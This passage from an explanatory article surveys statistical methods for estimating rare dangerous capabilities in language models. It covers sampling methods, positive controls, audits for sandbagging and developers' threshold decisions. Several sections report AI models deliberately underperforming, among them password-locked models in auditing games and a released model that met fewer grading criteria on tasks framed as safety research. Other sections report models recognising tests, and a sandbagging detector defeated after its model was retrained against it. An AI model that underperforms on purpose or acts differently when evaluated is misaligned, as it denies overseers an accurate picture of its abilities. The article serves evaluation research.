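An evaluator who can reach the rare event in stages doesn't need to extrapolate. Eshra and colleagues do this with their RareTrap method, which needs a score for how close each response comes to the event. For runaway output, the score is the length of the response.

Suppose an evaluator tries 200 random prompts and keeps the 20 with the longest responses. The length of the shortest of those 20 responses becomes the threshold. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the 20 prompts, keeping a change only if the response stays above the threshold, until there are 200 prompts again. Keeping the top 20 of these sets a higher threshold, and the process repeats. Each threshold cuts the remaining probability to about a tenth, as long as the random changes preserve how common the prompts originally were relative to each other.

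If the evaluator passes four thresholds this way, and 60 of the last 200 responses are long enough to count, the estimated rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 60/200 = 3 in 100,000

Because the survivors carry over, this takes about 920 responses. A direct test of 920 random prompts would have about a 3% chance of including at least one success. The estimate is still rough. Prompts derived from the same survivor are not independent, and even if all the prompts were, the standard error would be about 44% of the estimate.

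Eshra and colleagues tested RareTrap on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured runaway length and, for the open-weight models, endless repetition, but did not test dangerous skills. GPT-5.4 used at least 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of the random prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its higher reasoning setting, did so on about 0.03%. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the original prompts with a safety filter, so the Claude estimate describes the model and the filter together.

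Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy at much lower rates. Its main advantage is that it needs only prompts and responses, so outside evaluators can use it on commercial models.

The method is harder to apply to a skill, because the evaluator needs a score that rises before the model succeeds. The number of steps an agent completes in a simulated network attack could work, but a question that the model gets either right or wrong provides no intermediate score.

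*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a score where no natural one exists. It uses the activations of a judge model (its internal numbers as it processes text) to measure how close a conversation is to known failures. In tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, the estimates differed from reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the real accuracy is unclear. The method also requires labelled failures, which an evaluator doesn't have for a skill that nobody has seen.

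### Sampling where success is likely

Importance sampling, described earlier for choosing which responses to label, can also choose which inputs to test. Suppose the model succeeds only on prompts with a certain feature, and 1 in 10,000 inputs has that feature. If the evaluator makes these prompts half of the test, each one gets a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. If 100 of 1,000 trials then succeed, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 1/5,000, or 2 in 100,000.

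The difficulty is finding the feature. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a program to search for it in language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens for which this had a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured these probabilities using about 4 billion random inputs, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate them.

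Importance sampling generally gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the probability from its tail. Both were better than random sampling. Importance sampling usually returns zero if the search finds no input that produces the behavior. Activation extrapolation can still give an estimate in that case, though it may be badly wrong if the fitted distribution has the wrong shape.

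The best method also depends on which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's activations. When both kinds of error were penalised about equally, this method beat the best activation extrapolation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalised much more, the extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that may be an advantage when the risk is catastrophic.

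Other work applies importance sampling to larger models and longer responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which kinds of input a model tends to get wrong and tests the model on those more often. For models with error rates of about 0.1% to 0.01%, it reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 100 million trials to measure a rate of 0.01% that precisely. The method relies on errors clustering in recognisable kinds of input, and it has to find some errors before it can learn which kinds those are.

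*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps the query fixed and changes the model. The researchers alter the activations of a copy of the model to make harmful responses more common, sample from the copy, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. This can estimate how often the model fails to refuse, even when such failures are rare, but it doesn't help if the altered copy also lacks the skill.

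In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also fix the prompt. They repeatedly cut a response at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and favour the versions with unusual properties. They tested this on a tiny model trained on children's stories and estimated how often it wrote text that was unusually hard to read.

| Method | Access it needs | What the researchers tested |
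|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Probabilities of a given answer, or many samples per query | Dangerous information and misaligned choices |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Runaway length and repetition |
| Wang and colleagues | Labelled failures and a judge model's activations | Jailbreaks |
| Wu and Hilton | The model's internals and an exact description of the input distribution | Single tokens from very small models |
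| Parulekar and Liu | The model's activations | Single tokens from very small models |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Control over the inputs, and graded answers | Errors on tasks that models nearly always get right |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | The model's activations and the probabilities of its responses | Harmful responses to a given query |
| Dorman and colleagues | Ability to restart the model partway through a response | Unusual text from a very small model |

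None of these experiments measured a rare dangerous skill. An evaluator could in principle adapt the altered-copy method by fine-tuning a copy on demonstrations of capability C, having it write solutions, and checking how likely the original model would be to write each one. For long solutions, though, the weights would vary so much that a few solutions would dominate the estimate. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 1% per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token solution differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

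### Replaying real conversations

The methods described so far do not specify which input distribution to use. Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts for OpenAI models were discussed earlier, base it on real use. They take ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Graders then check the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding business accounts and conversations with attached files.

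The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues published their hypotheses before looking at the results. They predicted that simulation would beat the simplest forecast, which is that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but, contrary to their prediction, no better on average. It did have an advantage in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of them.

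The simple forecast did much better on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The previous model's rate, 11 per 100,000, was about three times too low, compared with 21 times for the simulation. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

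They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of real conversations with GPT-5.4. An audit of roughly 700,000 conversations found none. The threshold comes from a calculation like the one for zero successes, but with stricter requirements. A kind of misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds, the total chance of a miss would rise to 5%.

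The calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten or more times. The evidence for this is thin. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking in simulated conversations before GPT-5.1 was released, but this is only one positive control. If the audit recognised only half the cases, the threshold would double to about 0.006%.

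Ordinary conversations are also poorly suited to detecting a dangerous skill. If 1 in 100,000 conversations calls for capability C, about seven in a sample of 700,000 will call for it. Even if the model succeeded in all seven, that would be fewer than the ten cases the audit is supposed to catch. Williams and colleagues accept that simulation can miss such rare failures and recommend other tests for them.

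### Kinds of behaviour not yet seen

An evaluator may also want to know how much a set of probes has missed altogether. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, answers this from the kinds of behaviour that appeared exactly once:

chance that the next probe shows a new kind = kinds seen once / number of probes

If 1,000 probes turn up 14 kinds of behaviour that each appear only once, the estimate is 14/1,000, or 1.4%. This is because if each probe were moved in turn to the end of the sequence, 14 of the 1,000 would show a behaviour that no earlier probe had shown.

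The Good–Turing estimate covers all unseen kinds of behaviour together, and most of them may be harmless. For one named capability that never appeared in the 1,000 probes, the zero-success bound of 0.3% is tighter. Good–Turing is more useful for behaviour that nobody thought to name. Its estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts behaviour, because with narrower categories, more kinds appear only once.

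If every kind has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but the search may still have missed some kinds. A kind that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 probes on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, extend the idea to estimate how many new kinds would appear in a much longer search. The basic formula for another t times as many probes is

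new kinds = t × (seen once) − t² × (seen twice) + t³ × (seen three times) − …

If 14 kinds have been seen once, 6 twice, 3 three times and none more often, another 1,000 probes should reveal 14 − 6 + 3 = 11 new kinds. For another 100,000 probes, the same formula gives nearly 3 million, which is absurd. Li and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version that gives less weight to the later terms.

Researchers asked nine models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases thousands of times, and checked the names against reference works. GPT-4o named 702 valid theorems and GPT-3.5 named 868. When the researchers added an estimate of the theorems each model could have named but hadn't, the totals were 1,189 for GPT-4o and 1,064 for GPT-3.5, which reversed their ranking.

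Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but in their results for theorems and diseases, the share was above 50% in 21 of 36 cases. The estimates also extrapolate to 100 times as many answers as the models gave, and nobody checked them against a search of that size. The method is further limited for dangerous skills, because knowing the name of a theorem is very different from being able to prove it.

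### Skills that give no warning

All these methods can fail when the sampled data contains no sign of the capability. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 includes a detail that lets the model use capability C, and that the model succeeds on 90% of those queries but has effectively zero chance of success on any other. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 2% chance of including a query with that detail.

If the test misses the skill, the ten highest scores contain no trace of it, and the fitted line predicts a negligible risk. Splitting does no better, because the top 10% of responses are no closer to success than the rest. Importance sampling returns zero unless its search happens to find the missing detail. Good–Turing estimation cannot distinguish this unseen behaviour from a harmless one.

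Among 100,000 real queries, there is an 86% chance that at least one includes the detail. The person who sends that query can reuse it and share it, and anyone who uses it will succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate across all queries, about 1 in 55,000, would therefore badly understate the danger.

A larger sample would eventually include that query, unless the sampled distribution excludes the detail entirely. The detail might come from a paper published after the test, or from a tool that users connect to the model later. Evaluators can add such inputs only if someone thinks of them, so it makes sense to have experts write queries with the documents and tools that a capable attacker would have. Those queries show whether the model can succeed with that help, but not how often real users will provide it.

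## Measuring what the test would miss

If a model never shows a capability, an evaluator can't learn from its responses whether the test would detect it. But they can run the same test on positive controls, which are cases already known to contain the capability. The share of controls that the test catches estimates its sensitivity.

### Three kinds of positive control

Different controls check different links in the evaluation.

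| Control | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A model that has the skill and shows it openly | Items, prompts, tools and grader working together | Whether the test finds a skill that a model hides |
| A model with a planted, hidden skill | Whether elicitation overcomes the hiding | Whether other models hide skills in the same way |
| Known positives mixed in among the transcripts | The grader, and the search that decides what it reads | Whether the test can get a capable model to produce such a transcript |

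The simplest first step is to test a model that openly shows the capability. If that model fails the 12 C items in the running example, the test is probably at fault.

Training a model to hide a planted skill may have destroyed the skill, so testers need proof that it is still there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, required each planted model to score at least 10 percentage points higher when unlocked than when locked, with a statistically significant difference on 100 samples. With 12 items, an exact two-sided test would need at least six that the model solves only when unlocked, even if it solves none only when locked.

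The easiest way to check what a search misses is to see whether it finds known positives among the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an unplanned example. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems, and found three. It later learned that the search had omitted some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

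The wider search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 40% to 100%. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search, so the search may be better at finding them than at finding other incidents. Planting extra positives among the original 141,000 transcripts would not have exposed the first failure, because the missing incident was outside that set. Evaluators should therefore plant known positives in the raw logs, before anyone decides which transcripts to search.

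### How well a procedure separates models

A high success rate on capable models proves nothing by itself. Kaur compares two rates. For a capability test, q1 is the probability that the procedure reports the skill in a model that has it, and q0 is the probability that it reports the skill in a model that lacks it. Her measure of how well one null result separates the two is

κ = |log2[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]|

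κ is measured in bits. When q1 is larger than q0, each bit halves the odds that the model has the skill, and n independent repetitions provide nκ bits. For the campaign in her earlier example, with rates of 90% and 10%, κ is 3.17 bits. If both rates were 90%, κ would be zero. This could easily happen with a grader that accepts fluent wrong answers, and a reader who saw only the 90% success rate could not detect it.

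Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the evaluator initially gives the model a 10% chance of having capability C, or odds of 1 to 9. A clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.21, which lowers the probability to about 2.3%.

However, the evaluator has to estimate the 80% from only a few controls. The table shows how much uncertainty remains when the test finds 80% of the controls.

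| Controls found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Probability of capability C after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 6.1% to 0.3% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% | 3.8% to 1.2% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 3.0% to 1.7% |

With ten controls, the same clean result could leave a risk of about 6%, more than twice the headline figure. Even that estimate assumes the controls are independent. Ten models made from one base model by the same training method might provide only as much information as about two independent controls, based on the design effect at a correlation of 0.5.

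Measuring the false-alarm rate requires separate controls, models known to lack the skill. Even if the test flags none of ten such models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, the probability of capability C after a clean result would be 2.9%, barely higher than the 2.3% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But a flag would raise the probability from 10% to only about 26%, instead of 64%. An evaluator who mainly wants to make safety claims should therefore spend most of the budget on controls that have the skill, while one who mainly wants to raise alarms also needs controls that lack it.

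### Can evaluators find a planted skill?

Researchers usually plant a hidden skill by "password-locking" a model, or training it to do badly unless its input contains a trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues used such models in 2024 to study whether evaluators could draw out an ability that was known to be there. Taylor and colleagues, at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set a harder problem by mixing the locked models with harmless ones.

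In their game, a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests. A blue team tried to find the underperforming models without knowing how many there were. It had 160 person-hours to do this without training the models, then another 80 in which training was allowed.

| Stage | Hidden skills found | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Models classified correctly |
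|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the blue team was confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, but this model was hiding its abilities. At both stages, the blue team flagged a larger share of the harmless models than of the deceptive ones, so by Kaur's reasoning a clean verdict was, if anything, a bad sign. Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team. Finding one out of two is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 1% to 99%.

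One of the two deceptive models underperformed across many kinds of task and the other only on hacking challenges, a difference that matters for rare skills. The blue team caught the first in the second stage, when training on a single correct demonstration produced large gains. After better prompts raised the other model's hacking score by 8 points, the team put the chance that it was holding back at 75%. But the team ran out of time to train that model on a hacking demonstration and lowered the estimate to 45%. Later analysis suggested that one such demonstration would have exposed the model.

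Training on tasks where the models were not holding back did not help. This counts against the safer kind of fine-tuning described earlier, which uses only harmless tasks. An evaluator can detect broad underperformance with almost any task, but narrow underperformance may appear only in tests of the skill itself, for which there are few items and perhaps no safe demonstrations.

Training on a correct demonstration of the tested task fully restored the performance of both deceptive models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing underperformance, but consider it less reliable for diagnosing the problem. Removing underperformance is usually enough for a capability test, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do rather than why it failed before.

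A detector that passes one planted control may fail the next. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Lip, 2026) found that, in small open-weight models, a text-based audit's AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.56, barely better than chance, after two rounds of retraining the planted model against it. Another type of detector in the study flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models. Even if it caught every deceptive model, its flag would raise the odds of deception by only about 1%.

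### A few bad training examples

Harmful behaviour can also enter a model through a small part of its fine-tuning data. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless training sets and tried to distinguish the resulting models from clean ones. The method runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, filters out changes in style, and measures how far the model's internal activity has shifted. It requires a trusted copy of the original model but no labelled examples of harm.

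In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the method separated contaminated from clean versions almost perfectly when only 1% of the examples were harmful (AUROC 1.000, with a 95% interval down to 0.997). A method that looked for harm in the model's generated text found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

Parekh claims the 1% result for four models, but three of the results are at 5% or 10% contamination, and one of those three models had an AUROC of about 0.82. Detection was also weaker, at 0.82 to 0.86, after LoRA fine-tuning, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The largest of the four models had 2 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

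Puzzlingly, the gap between contaminated and clean models was only slightly larger at 20% contamination (3.7 standard deviations) than at 1% (3.3), so the score is a poor measure of how much contamination there is. Parekh calculates that the method could detect contamination as low as 0.3%, but this assumes that the gap grows in proportion to contamination, which these figures contradict.

The experiment planted harmful advice rather than a skill. Training on a harmless legal persona produced no signal, so the test avoided a false alarm in that case. But a narrow technical skill learned from ordinary-looking documents might also produce no signal.

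### When the tests stop short

A test's sensitivity also depends on how capable the model is, because evaluators tend to have fewer tests for extreme skills than for moderate ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how this affects early warning. They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assign each level u a detection rate r(u). The evaluator's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects it. If a model has reached level y, the probability that the tests have missed its crossing of a threshold y* is

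P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to y

When the rate is constant over a range, the integral is the rate times the width of the range. The table gives the chance that a model at level 10 has crossed the threshold unnoticed. The rates are illustrative and reproduce the pattern that Bova and colleagues report.

| Threshold | Detection rate | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
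| 5 | 0.5 at every level | e^(−0.5 × 5) = 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 41% |
| 8 | 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | e^(−0.1 × 2) = 82% |

Raising the detection rate below level 6 from 0.5 to 2 would reduce the 41% to 9% but leave the 82% unchanged, because more tests of easy skills don't help an evaluator notice a threshold beyond those skills.

If evaluators moved all the tests to the highest levels, however, they would badly underestimate models until the models had already passed the threshold, and they would notice the crossing later. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

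The model's main weakness for rare skills is its single scale, because a language model could reach level 8 in one laboratory technique and level 3 in everything else. The formula also counts each further level as an independent chance of detection, which is too optimistic if the same poor prompt or grader spoils every test. Detection rates are hardest to measure at the highest levels, because when no model has yet reached a skill, there is no openly capable model to use as a control.

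### Models that recognise a test

Kaur points out that the q1 measured on a reference model can also overstate the procedure's power on the real target, if the target behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. Suppose a test finds capability C in 80% of openly capable models, but a share h of dangerous models would hide it completely. The real sensitivity is then 0.8 × (1 − h). With h at a quarter, the clean result in the earlier example leaves a 4.5% chance that the model has capability C, instead of 2.3%. With h at a half, the chance is 6.6%.

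Nobody knows h, but developers' recent findings suggest that evaluators can't assume it is zero. OpenAI reports that its models recognise tests more easily with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly matching cases from real use. In 57% to 84% of the test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

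All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. How they interpreted the test's goal seemed to matter more than whether they recognised that it was a test. Attempts that identified the right goal succeeded 61% of the time, while those that assumed the opposite goal, resisting malicious instructions, succeeded 23% of the time. This test measured behaviour, but the same mistake could lower a capability score. A model that mistakes a chemistry question for a test of refusal may decline to answer or give a deliberately vague reply.

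A released model has also underperformed without anyone planting the behaviour. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI report on coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was presented as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. OpenAI had first noticed the problem in ordinary work, where its automated monitors did not flag it as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the model was being strategic. He thinks it may have found the tasks dubious and been reluctant to refuse openly.

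For an evaluator, the motive matters less than the lost performance. Running the same items under several descriptions is an easy way to look for this loss, but on 12 items the difference between 16% and 10% would be about two successes instead of one. A model that holds back equally under every description would show no difference.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests, either because people tell them to or by their own choice. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts, and plans to keep using other evidence, such as monitoring models in use. These steps are sensible, but monitoring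 may reveal a rare skill only after someone has used it.

Outside reviewers have not yet measured how often the tests miss a hidden skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the report, so it could check Anthropic's reasoning but could not measure that rate.

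### Are planted skills realistic?

A critic could object that the planted models hide skills because researchers trained them to underperform, whereas a real model might come to underperform by accident or choose to do so to reach some other goal. A detection rate measured on planted models may therefore be wrong for real ones.

Taylor and colleagues accept this and say the error could go either way. A planted model may be harder to catch because it underperforms without reasoning about it, leaving no incriminating reasoning to read. But it may be easier to fix, since a model with its own reasons for hiding a skill might resist the training that restores performance in a password-locked model.

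There seems to be less reason than in 2025 to expect that a real model would reveal deliberate underperformance in its reasoning. In most of the sessions where OpenAI noticed Astra underperforming, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model can also be aware of a test without saying so. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one audit from transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but cautions that this is far from sufficient.

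The objection weakens a good result on planted models more than a bad one. An audit that finds every planted skill shows only that it can find skills hidden in that way. If it misses a skill researchers know is there, its other clean results deserve much less trust, unless there is a specific reason to think that hidden skills are easier to find in real models. Planted models are also the only controls that let researchers decide in advance which skill is hidden and then confirm that it is present.

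Evaluators can partly answer the objection by using several kinds of control and basing their calculations on the lowest sensitivity they find. Models like Astra, which developers caught underperforming in ordinary work, would be useful additional controls because nobody trained them to hide anything. An audit team could try to identify such a model without being told which one it was. These controls would still represent only the kinds of underperformance that someone has already noticed.

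## Reporting a weak signal and deciding on it

Tests for a rare capability often neither show it nor rule it out, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. One rule is to add safeguards only if a test has shown the capability. This risks releasing a dangerous model without them because the test was too weak to detect the capability. The other rule is to add safeguards unless a test has ruled the capability out, which means some models will get safeguards they don't need.

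### Opposite answers to the same result

In the running example, suppose the developer wants extra safeguards on any model that can solve at least 25% of tasks needing capability C. The 12 C items are open questions, the model gets one attempt at each, and an expert confirms every success. A model with a true rate of exactly 25% has a 3% chance of solving none of them and a 1.4% chance of solving seven or more. At the 5% level, zero successes rule out a rate of 25%, seven or more show a higher rate, and one to six are inconclusive.

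If the model solves two items, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 2% to 48%. A developer would then add safeguards under the second rule but not under the first. The table shows how often each rule leads to safeguards.

| True success rate | Act once shown (seven or more successes) | Act unless ruled out (one or more successes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost never | 11% |
| 5% | almost never | 46% |
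| 40% | 16% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 67% | almost always |

The first rule fails to trigger safeguards 84% of the time for a model that solves 40% of such tasks. The second triggers them nearly half the time for a model that solves only 5%. Suppose one model in ten solves 40% of the tasks and the rest solve 5%. The second rule then does less harm on average if a miss is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard.

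More items bring the two rules closer together. With 100 items, only results from 18 to 32 successes are inconclusive. With a lower threshold, however, 12 items can be too few for the second rule to be useful. Even if the model fails all 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, so a developer with a 10% threshold would add safeguards whatever the model did. The developer would need at least 29 items for any result to change that decision.

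### How developers have decided

OpenAI followed the second rule in July 2025 when, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users, as "High" in biology. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) records a similar decision. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that its ASL-3 safety standard covers, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

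Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic test that compared groups of 8 to 10 people. They had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group could also use Claude without safeguards. If graders had only passed or failed each plan, a significant difference between groups of nine (one-sided, 5% level) would have required at least four passes with Claude, even if no plan passed without it. Graders used a detailed rubric, which provides more information than a pass or fail, but the groups were still very small.

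How refusals are scored can also decide a borderline case. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer biology questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a test of biological risk knowledge, just below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for a High classification. Counting refusals as correct answers raised the score to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High threshold in three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification.

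That adjustment applies the second rule to individual questions, since it assumes the model can answer any question it refuses. This seems right for a capability test. Astra scored only 63.3% before any adjustment, but because it has the same weights as Rosalind, the 15-point gap between them is weak evidence that Rosalind is more capable.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to the system card, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model.

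Anthropic has had limited confidence in its CB-2 judgements. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also updated the threshold for novel weapons in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, so the successive judgements are harder to compare.

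Anthropic seems to use a different rule for each threshold. It now presumes that its strongest models have reached CB-1, which is reasonable because some of the tests can barely separate them. *Section 2*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 on long virology tasks. For CB-2, Anthropic relies on weaknesses it has observed, which better tools or prompts might remove. Its safeguards are more cautious than its verdict, since it released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5.

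The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 shows how hard the CB-2 decision has become. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the card's results from two scenarios with 16 participants each. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, although self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison with an unassisted group.

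Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The critic agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. That question deserves an answer because one measure nearly doubled while another stayed low, and readers can't tell which one Anthropic would have acted on.

OpenAI's newer tests are also small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which the model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each academic supplied three results, and results from the same academic had a correlation of 0.5, the test would provide about as much information as ten or eleven independent results.

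### A trial in which almost nobody succeeded

Many of these decisions depend on whether a model would help a person in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to language models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

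Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the group with language models would have given that group the higher rate.

The result is therefore evidence against a large effect on this outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might raise a safety concern, and the interval excludes an increase that large but not a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group.

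Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that chance would produce about 6% of the time. More people with models also completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the benefit is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as confirmed.

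The trial is also out of date as a guide to current models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in August 2025, partway through. SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If wrong advice held people back, more accurate models might help them more.

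The result also doesn't show how much a skilled user would gain. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a weak result only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. Kaur proposes a template with more than 20 fields, most of which need no new measurements. The table shows a shortened version with eight fields for a rare capability, filled in for the trial's main result.

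| What to report | The trial of novices |
|---|---|
| The claim and its threshold, set in advance | Preregistered outcome, but no agreed level of dangerous uplift |
| The unit of trial | One person |
| Items in each category | Three core tasks |
| Attempts | Unlimited within the sessions |
| Exact counts and interval | 4 of 77 and 5 of 76; ratio from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grader error | Blinded staff applied fixed criteria, largely with laboratory instruments |
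| Positive-control result | Missing: neither group had help known to work |
| Elicitation | Named models without safety classifiers; four hours of training |

The lack of a positive control matters most. A third group working with an experienced tutor would have shown whether good help can raise the completion rate within eight weeks. Without that group, we can't tell whether the models were of little use or the whole sequence was too difficult for almost any novice to complete in that time. The gains on individual steps suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

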